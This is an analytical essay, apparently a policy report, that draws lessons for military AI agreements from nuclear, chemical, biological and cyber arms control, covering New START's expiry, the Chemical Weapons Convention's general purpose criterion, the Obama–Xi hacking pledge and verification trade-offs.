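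A survey about an imaginary war does not show how a president would behave, and Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders. The taboo probably added something to military caution, but the records do not show how much. A similar taboo would be difficult to establish for most military AI. The nuclear taboo grew around a clear line, because a state has either used a nuclear weapon or it has not, and pictures of Hiroshima are widely known. Armies already use AI to find targets every day, and few people could say exactly when it contributed to a death. A taboo against letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon is an exception, because no state is known to have done it and the line is easy to understand.

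### What the United States shared about nuclear safety

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, the coded locks that many of its warheads still carry. It also had a strong interest in the Soviet Union locking its own weapons, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed Americans.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build something similar. Popular accounts sometimes say that Washington gave Moscow the technology, but it shared mostly the idea rather than designs or hardware, and Soviet engineers developed their own controls.

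Research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding helps explain why sharing so often stops there. In 2024 he compared successful and failed American efforts to cooperate on safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarises his findings, the more complex a safety technology is, the more closely the two sides' specialists must work together and the more they must trust each other, because each may reveal secrets. A simple lock is easy to describe in a speech, but American engineers built later versions deep into the warhead's electronics, so explaining those would have meant explaining part of the weapon.

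Closer help came after the Cold War, when Russia was short of money and relations were good. American specialists worked at Russian sites to improve fences, alarms and the accounting of nuclear material. American cooperation with China grew out of the political opening of the early 1970s and covered nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Official cooperation has since stopped, although Chinese and American experts met at the centre in July 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which helped to organise the meeting.

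AI powers could begin with something like McNaughton's speech. An armed force could publish its rules for testing a targeting system without revealing much about the system itself. Helping a rival protect its model weights from theft would be riskier, because the same knowledge could help the rival steal weights or keep spies out of its own models.

### The agreements in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty caps American and Russian strategic weapons. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump called this a "good idea" but his government never formally replied, and that on the day the treaty lapsed he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey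 Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

That leaves some restraint, but either side can end it quickly. FAS estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed forces if they loaded every missile and bomber to the maximum, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but loading its submarines would take many months. The two countries also no longer exchange information or meet in the commission where they discussed problems, and NTI thinks this will encourage each to plan for the worst.

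China is the main obstacle to a successor agreement. The United States wants China's growing arsenal included, but China says the two largest nuclear powers must cut theirs first. In September 2026 Trump proposed talks among all three countries during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, and the Kremlin called talks with Washington "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026).

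The NPT remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption. The next review conference will be in 2031.

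Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the dispute over Iran and the five recognised nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, although they agreed on little else. The dispute over Iran may do more lasting damage, because a government that has accepted inspections and sees another inspected country bombed has less reason to think that treaty membership protects it.

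### Which conditions hold for military AI

Several of these agreements followed a scare. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, and collisions at sea led to the 1972 agreement, so a near miss can be enough to produce modest rules. Major powers have not yet had a publicly known near miss involving military AI. Several other conditions recur across the agreements, and they hold for only some uses of military AI.

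| Condition | Nuclear example | Military AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The restrained act endangers the state that does it | Collisions at sea, fallout | Holds for false warnings and runaway drones, but not for finding enemy submarines |
| More capability brings little extra advantage | SALT, once both sides could retaliate | Does not hold for AI in general |
| Each side can detect a serious breach | Tests in the atmosphere | Mostly does not hold for software |
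| Governments control what they promise to limit | Warheads and warships | Holds for orders to armed forces, but not for commercial or downloadable models |
| Specialists meet regularly | The annual naval meetings | Only beginning between the United States and China |
| Leaders keep the agreement separate from other disputes | New START until 2023 | Doubtful |

The condition about extra capability matters most for ambitious agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state is sure it can retaliate, and that AI has no obvious plateau like this. A government that expects the next model to bring another military advantage has little reason to accept a ceiling. A numerical treaty like New START is therefore a poor model for AI at present. So is the Baruch Plan, because it would have required each side to expose itself before it could trust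 the other.

Keeping AI separate from other disputes will also be difficult. FAS notes that Russia now refuses to discuss arms control apart from the wider relationship, and that China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could be cut off in the same way, but they require much less than arms control does. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats them as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they would not change the balance of power and include no verification or enforcement. The 1963 hotline had the same limits, and the superpowers agreed to it nine years before they first limited missile launchers.

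## What the chemical and biological weapons bans achieved

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often look to the chemical and biological weapons agreements because these outlaw whole categories of weapon, while most nuclear agreements limit weapons that their owners keep. Governments took 94 years to get from a first promise about poison gas to a full ban on chemical weapons, with inspectors. They negotiated the ban on biological weapons in about three years but did not provide for inspectors.

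### Poison gas from 1899 to 1925

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No such shell existed yet. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered. The United States did not join the agreement. The ban applied only in wars between countries that had joined, and it lapsed if any other country entered the fighting.

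In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The attack did not violate the wording of the ban because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, gives an estimate of 1.3 million gas casualties in the war, including 90,000 deaths. The death rate of about 7 percent was well below that for bullets and shells, which gives the German argument some support.

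The broken promise still made the Geneva Protocol of 1925 easier to accept, because diplomats could present the protocol as a restatement of old law. Chemical manufacturers and army gas departments in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs and funding after the war, so they exaggerated the power of gas and frightened the public into wanting a ban. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

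The Geneva Protocol forbids using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Most members reserved the right to ignore it against any state that broke it first, so in practice it was a no-first-use pledge, as Price notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995).

The US Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974. In an early debate, Senator David Reed complained that it would make American soldiers bayonet their enemies or riddle them with bullets when they could have blinded them for an hour with gas. Some defenders of autonomous weapons now argue similarly that the new weapon is kinder than the old ones. Reed's side kept the United States out for half a century, but the rule still spread to other countries.

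### Who used gas, and against whom

In the Second World War the main powers held large stocks of gas but did not use it in battle against one another. Price and Tannenwald write that historians largely agree on three reasons: each side feared retaliation, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and armies were not ready to use it. They think the armies were unready partly because law and public disgust had kept officers from treating gas as a normal weapon.

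Their best evidence is that American forces in the Pacific did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels, although it would have been very effective there and Japan could not have retaliated with gas. But President Franklin Roosevelt strongly opposed gas, and American resistance to it was weakening by the time he died in April 1945. The war ended four months later, so nobody knows how long the restraint would have lasted.

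States did use gas on people who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. In March 1988, an Iraqi gas attack killed as many as 5,000 people in the town of Halabja. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule against it. Other governments did little to punish Iraq at the time.

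### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1993 states signed a much stronger treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. It took effect in 1997. *Information About the Convention*, from India's treaty authority, NACWC, explains that a new member has 30 days to declare its weapons, the plants that made them and its plans for destroying them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then watch the destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site on another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

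Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC. Chemistry World reported that a plant in Kentucky processed the last American rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin on 7 July 2023, and that the OPCW confirmed the world's declared chemical stockpiles were gone. No nuclear agreement has come close to eliminating the world's nuclear stockpiles.

A state may not declare all its weapons, as Syria's case shows. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept some weapons, and international investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights.

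The OPCW's inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they learned much more only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and a new government showed them some of what was missing. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria had regained its vote a month earlier (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)).

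### Limited usefulness or a taboo

One explanation for the restraint is that gas was not very useful. Dasdan describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, difficult to control and often less effective than conventional ones, which made them easy to give up. Soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, and the wind can blow gas back at the attacker. This explanation fits the list of victims well, since the Ethiopians, many of the Iranians and the people of Ghouta had little or no protection.

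Price argues instead that a taboo grew and changed what governments were willing to consider. He and Tannenwald point out that military staffs have often judged gas useful, and that experts never settled whether it was. In his account the taboo owes a lot to luck, including the 1899 promise that nobody took seriously and the lobbying that backfired. Past non-use then became an argument against future use. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it in the war, though nobody in the room knew why Germany had held back.

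The best evidence for a taboo is that governments lie about using gas, which they would have much less reason to do if they thought of it as an ordinary weapon. The taboo may still not stop them from using it. Price (2013) argued that the Ghouta attack had strengthened the taboo, since both sides in Syria denied responsibility and the international outcry was so wide, but he was writing two months after the attack, before it was clear that Syria would keep using chemical weapons. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists reasons for doubt: the threatened air strikes never came, the UN Security Council could not agree on a way to assign blame, and prosecutions looked unlikely.

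The two explanations work better together. Because gas had limited value, governments could renounce it without losing much, and the stigma then made it harder to take up again where it would have helped, such as in the Pacific caves. The trenches in Ukraine may be another such place. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. Russia denied it.

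The explanations lead to different predictions for military AI, which most governments expect to be highly valuable. If usefulness determines what states give up, they will give up only what they hardly want, such as software that launches nuclear missiles, and will refuse to give up drones that keep working when jammed. If a taboo can be enough, states could also restrict a useful weapon, but they would have to establish the taboo before their armies got used to the weapon. It is already too late to do that for decision-support systems.

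It is less clear whether autonomous weapons carry a stigma. Ukraine's defence ministry openly describes the advantages of drones that can complete a mission alone, and governments don't talk about gas that way. But Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants in Gaza, so letting a machine pick out people may already carry some stigma. Price also thinks familiarity matters. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he said that the public never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas as it did to pictures of bombing. Videos of drones chasing individual soldiers have been common since the invasion of Ukraine. Human pilots steer most of those drones, but viewers may be used to the sight by the time software takes over.

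### A ban on purposes

The 1899 ban covered a type of shell, and Germany got around it with cylinders. The authors of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this mistake with a rule known as the general purpose criterion. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The convention permits four kinds of purpose:

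- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone
- law enforcement, including riot control

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers important weapons ingredients that also have some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. Novichok, the Soviet-designed nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, was not on any schedule at the time, but the convention still prohibited that use.

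Chlorine is not on the schedules either. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* puts world production at more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much to inspect. A waterworks can legally keep 20 tonnes to disinfect a city's water. If the air force takes one tonne, puts it in barrels and drops them on a town, that tonne is a chemical weapon, although the chlorine has not changed. An inspector might recognise the weapon before anyone used it, because an airbase does not need a tonne of chlorine or barrels with fins.

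A similar rule for AI could treat person-recognition software as part of a forbidden weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the rest of the system fits that purpose.

| | Chlorine | Software that recognises people |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Disinfecting water | Finding survivors after an earthquake |
| Forbidden | Filling a bomb | Guiding an armed drone to people whom no human has selected |
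| Signs of the purpose | The amount, bomb casings, filling equipment | A warhead, and code that connects recognition to the decision to attack |
| Hard case | A large unexplained stock at an airbase | An armed drone that waits for a human's approval until an update removes that step |

This works fairly well as a definition. It covers models that do not exist yet and needs no limit on computing power. States could add a schedule of weapons to declare, such as every drone whose software can select the target, but the ban would not depend on keeping that list up to date. The pledge to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is already a rule of this kind, because it forbids one purpose without restricting the software itself.

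The comparison fails for the hard case in the table. Armies may not use the toxicity of any chemical as a method of warfare, so an inspector who finds a shell full of chlorine does not need to ask how the army meant to use it. Under the treaties now proposed, armies could still use AI to find and kill enemy soldiers if a human made the decision. The treaties would therefore permit some ordinary military uses of AI and forbid others, and a permitted drone could look identical to a forbidden one. An honest government could use a general purpose criterion for AI to work out what it may do, but the criterion would help an inspector much less than the chemical version does.

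### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It also defines what it bans by purpose rather than by substance. Members promise never to make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. UNODA counts 189 members, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

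The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, later said he had believed the United States was doing the same, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Neither side had inspectors who could have corrected that belief.

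In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have introduced declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Both objections can be true, because a cheat can clear out a laboratory before a visit, while an honest company may have to show its visitors a valuable production process.

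The first objection was still a little unfair. By the American definition, a treaty is verifiable only if others can detect a violation with high confidence before it becomes a military threat. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the protocol was not designed to pass that test, and that Mahley himself had told Congress a year earlier that the aim was more transparency. The United States may not deserve all the blame for the failure. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway.

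According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing compliance and verification, one of seven topics for a working group that reports to a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made progress on a way to review new science but remained divided over controls on sharing materials and technology.

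AI resembles biology more than chemistry in several ways. Chemical weapons usually take tonnes of material, but a few frozen vials can restart a biological programme, just as a copied file can restart an AI project. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Defensive work can look like offensive work too. A laboratory may need a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, and a team defending a network against AI-enabled attacks may need to build such attacks itself.

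The largest AI training runs, however, need huge data centres, which are much easier to spot than a biological laboratory. Armies also have stronger reasons to want AI than biological weapons. A contagious germ can spread to the attacker's own people, and most governments already had little military use for biological weapons when they gave them up. Military AI therefore poses some of the same inspection problems, and states would be much more tempted to cheat.

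### Stigma, usefulness and inspection

The Soviet and Syrian governments kept their programmes despite the stigma, but it forced them to hide the weapons, which made them less useful. A government cannot openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having, and ordinary units cannot train with it. Secrecy would be less of a burden for an army that cheated on an AI agreement, because its soldiers could train openly with a permitted drone and the army could install the forbidden software on the first day of a war.

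Inspection worked best on weapons that their owners had already decided to give up. The United States and Russia declared most of the world's chemical weapons and destroyed them under inspection, which let each confirm that the other was doing the same. Inspectors had far less success with the weapons that Syria meant to keep, though the Chemical Weapons Convention still got most of Syria's known stockpile out of the country during a civil war. The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members no way to inspect Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization.

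Both bans also came after the leading powers had lost interest in the weapons. Nixon gave up biological weapons when the United States already had plenty of nuclear ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons in 1990, as the Cold War was ending. None of the leading powers has lost interest in autonomous weapons. If the chemical and biological cases are a guide, an AI ban should start with the uses that armed forces want least, such as letting software launch nuclear weapons and perhaps weapons that rewrite their own target lists in flight.

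## What cyber norms achieved

Cyber operations resemble military AI more closely than gas or nuclear warheads do. The tools are software that states can easily hide, and private companies own most of the networks. In October 2015 Chris Painter, the US State Department's cyber coordinator, said he did not know what a "cyberarm" was, because the same piece of code could serve attack, research or defence (quoted in Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, 2015). Governments have therefore mostly tried to restrict how states use the code, through voluntary norms. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to their experience for lessons about cooperation and accountability in military AI.

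### The eleven norms of 2015

In June 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms, listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). One is that states should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Another is that they should not attack another country's cyber emergency teams or use their own for hacking. A third is that they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

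Under five more norms, states should protect their own infrastructure, help others whose infrastructure is under attack, keep hidden functions out of products, report software flaws, and cooperate against criminals and terrorists. The remaining three are broader. States should work together on security and respect human rights online. Before reacting to an incident, they should weigh all the evidence, including the difficulty of attribution (working out who carried out an attack).

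The infrastructure norm is the most important and has several gaps. It covers activity "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law" that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. One gap is that a hacker who breaks into a power company's systems and waits has not damaged anything. Damage that spreads by accident is arguably not intentional, and in wartime an attack on a grid that supplies an army may be lawful. The experts also wrote that the norms do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows.

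The norms added few obligations, but they gave governments an agreed description of bad conduct. The UN General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026).

### A permanent forum at the UN

The UN has held talks on cyber security since 1998, through six expert groups and then two working groups open to all members. The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed to create the UN's first permanent forum on the subject (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). This forum, the Global Mechanism, held its first full meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, it will meet every year and review its work every five years, with the first review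 in 2030.

By early December 2026 the Global Mechanism had settled its agenda but not agreed on any new norms. Its two specialist groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it, were due to meet for the first time on 7 December. The Mechanism decides by consensus. Its chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, asked members not to turn her proposals into "an endless negotiation over every word", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Members were still arguing about which outside organisations could attend.

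They also disagree about whether norms should be legally binding. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia called for binding agreements at the July meeting. Western governments would rather carry out the existing norms before writing new ones, and many suspect that Russia wants a treaty to justify state control of online information. Russia resists binding rules on autonomous weapons, so its support for a treaty seems to depend on whom the treaty would restrain.

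### The Obama–Xi pledge

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a much narrower promise, that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise still allowed spying on governments and armies. Officials would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cyber incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

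The United States had threatened China before the pledge. It charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, authorized cyber sanctions in April 2015, and was reportedly preparing to impose them on Chinese companies shortly before Xi's visit. The pledge was a real concession for China, while the United States gave up nothing because, the Obama administration (2015) said, it already did not spy for commercial gain. Rollins and colleagues wrote that this was apparently the first time Beijing had accepted the American distinction between spying for national security and spying for business.

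Detected break-ins by groups with suspected links to China fell sharply between 2014 and 2016. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that FireEye counted more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. A break-in that lasted several months is counted in each of them.

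Nearly half of that fall had occurred by July 2015, two months before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) therefore treats the pledge as one influence among several. Xi was bringing military hackers under tighter control, and an anti-corruption campaign was punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Public reports had exposed Chinese operations, and the American charges and threats of sanctions had given China more to lose from them. FireEye also suspected that China had temporarily reduced its operations to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit.

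Some of the fall may not have been real. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warns that Chinese hackers may have become harder to detect, and a critic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor thought the sample was too small to show a trend. An essay in Lawfare gives the pledge more credit because thefts of American intellectual property dropped quickly after it. Most experts thought the pledge had helped but were unsure how much, according to The Hill's *China’s anti-hacking pledge put to the test*.

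China might not have made the pledge without the threat of sanctions, so their effects are hard to separate. But the pledge specified what Beijing had to stop doing to avoid sanctions.

The wording also made a breach hard to prove. FireEye saw one group collecting files about navigation software from an American technology company, and those files could have helped either the Chinese military or a Chinese business. To show that the theft was commercial, investigators would have had to trace the files to a company that used them in a product. FireEye usually saw only the break-in, as one of its analysts explained in Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016).

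China made similar promises to Britain, Germany, the G20 and Australia, but by 2018 observers disagreed about whether it was keeping them. In April the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of obvious breaches, partly because the terms were so ambiguous. In July James Lewis, a cyber policy expert, said "most people think it's holding" but warned that the trade war could end the deal (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). In September an Australian institute concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia (Segal, *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property*).

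That December the United States charged two men over a hacking campaign it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and said the campaign broke the 2015 commitment. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Finland, Sweden and Denmark issued statements alongside the charges, according to the Justice Department's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018). Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the hacking went against China's promises to Britain and the G20, SecurityWeek reported. China denied the accusations.

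The pledge probably contributed to about two years of restraint. This was a modest success, and the pledge had three advantages over the UN norms: it covered one activity, involved two governments, and came with a credible threat of punishment.

### Ukraine's power grid, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon

The General Assembly adopted its resolution on the UN norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Western governments eventually blamed a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia, whose expert had agreed to the infrastructure norm six months before the first attack, denied responsibility.

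In June 2017 the same unit hid a destructive program, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The attackers may not have intended most of that damage, so a norm that forbids only intentional harm might not cover it. An autonomous weapon could cause the same problem.

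China's best-known operation against American infrastructure has caused no known damage. In February 2024 US agencies said that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications companies, and the agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. China denied this. Even if the agencies are right, China may not have broken the infrastructure norm, which does not mention preparing an attack. Other states probably benefit from this omission too. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

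### Why slow attribution weakens punishment

FireEye's analysts wrote that they never find a "smoking gun". They identify hackers by gradually combining clues such as language settings, working hours and reused tools. Attackers can fake some of these clues. In 2018, GRU hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program they had made to look North Korean.

Identifying the hackers does not prove that a government gave the order, since some hackers are contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers. Intelligence agencies sometimes have better evidence from inside the attacker's networks, but publishing that evidence could lead to them losing access. An accused government can then demand proof, knowing that its accusers will not release it.

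| Operation | Formal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | EU sanctions on the GRU unit, July 2020 | Four and a half years |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Joint blame in February 2018, US sanctions in March | About eight months |
| Volt Typhoon, from early 2019 or before | Public warning by the United States and four allies, May 2023 | At least four years |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Joint blame of Russia, May 2022 | Under three months |
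| Albanian government systems, July 2022 | Albania broke off relations with Iran, and the US imposed sanctions, September 2022 | Under two months |

Suppose a government gains 10 points from a cyberattack but loses 30 if it faces joint sanctions. If victims identify the attacker half the time, and their allies agree on sanctions in half of those cases, the expected loss is only 7.5 points and the attack is still worthwhile. A long delay lowers the expected loss further, because the leaders who ordered the attack may have left office before the sanctions begin.

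Attribution became faster in some later cases, but the disputes over it have continued. On the last day of the Global Mechanism's July meeting, Russia complained of "baseless accusations" about attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure. Ukraine replied that public attribution and sanctions were a joint protest against malicious behaviour.

### Failed rules or a standard for blame

The case that the norms failed is simple. Meyer thinks new technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced them. The GRU unit attacked Ukraine's grid again in 2022, after the United States and the EU had imposed sanctions. No government has publicly identified an operation it cancelled because of the norms.

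Defenders of the norms can answer that a broken rule may still be useful. After the attack on Albania, the United States accused Iran of disregarding the norm on critical infrastructure. The EU said the Viasat attack went against expectations that Russia itself had accepted. Citing the norms made it easier for governments to agree on what was wrong, including governments that were not victims and that also spy on their rivals.

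There is good evidence that governments use the norms to assign blame, but much less that blame has changed anyone's conduct. If the critics are right, voluntary AI declarations will restrain states only where they already want to hold back, and armed forces should not lower their defences because a rival has signed one. If the defenders are right, the declarations are worth having even if some states break them, but they must be worded so that outsiders can recognise a breach. They should also cover preparation for an attack and harm that spreads by accident, where the cyber norms have gaps. In either case, states need to do more than sign. Pawlak (2026) argues in *How the EU Implements the UN Cyber Norms* that norms matter mainly if governments turn them into laws, institutions and procedures.

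Attribution would be easier for some military AI than for cyberattacks, because a drone leaves wreckage that often shows who built it. But whether a state kept a pledge of human control depends on whether a person chose the target. The wreckage may not reveal this, and it would be as hard to prove as the commercial motive in the Obama–Xi pledge.

Outside companies would also see less of military AI than they saw of hacking. FireEye could count Chinese break-ins because it worked inside the victims' networks, but no independent company watches how armies use their AI. Companies that run models on their own servers can notice some misuse, though. In 2025, for example, Anthropic found that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using its Claude model to break into organisations.

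FireEye's data could help separate the effect of the pledge from the other explanations. The 262 break-ins included cases in Switzerland and Norway, which are outside the G20 and had no similar promise from China. If break-ins fell just as fast there, Xi's reforms or better hiding would be a more likely cause than the pledge. But only 80 cases, spread over 25 countries, occurred outside the United States, so researchers would also need data from other security companies.

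The best evidence that the UN norms changed states' behavior would come from inside governments. Planning documents or testimony might show that officials dropped a target because attacking it would break a norm, or that they feared other states would jointly blame them. Researchers could also check whether a state's hackers attack protected targets less after sanctions but keep attacking similar targets that the norms do not cover. A fall in attacks on both would suggest that something other than the norms was responsible.

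## Whether compliance could be checked

Victims of Chinese hacking let FireEye into their networks because they wanted its help. An army has no such reason to let a rival examine its AI, and has good reasons to refuse. Whether compliance with a military AI agreement can be checked therefore depends on what each side can safely reveal as well as what inspectors can find.

### How inspection can prevent an agreement

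Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think fear of cheating does not fully explain why arms control fails, though it is the usual explanation, because a government that meant to comply could end the suspicion by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Governments refuse because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn about permitted ones and how to attack the base they are visiting. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

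Inspections can prevent a deal if they expose too many of a state's secrets. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, its average gain from cheating is 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is 0.4. Inspectors therefore need at least a 40 percent chance of catching a violation to deter cheating. Suppose also that this much inspection exposes secrets worth 4 to the state, while the agreement is worth only 3 to it. The state would lose 1 by signing, so it would refuse even if it never meant to cheat. A method with the same chance of detection but half the exposure would let the state gain 1 by signing, which makes a deal possible.

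The required chance of detection also depends on the gain from undetected cheating. If that gain were only 1, a 14 percent chance of detection would be enough.

Iraq's experience before the 2003 war fits this account well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam kept inspectors out to protect himself, while senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons.

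Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, and Britain's naval minister feared that they would discover the "bareness of the cupboard".

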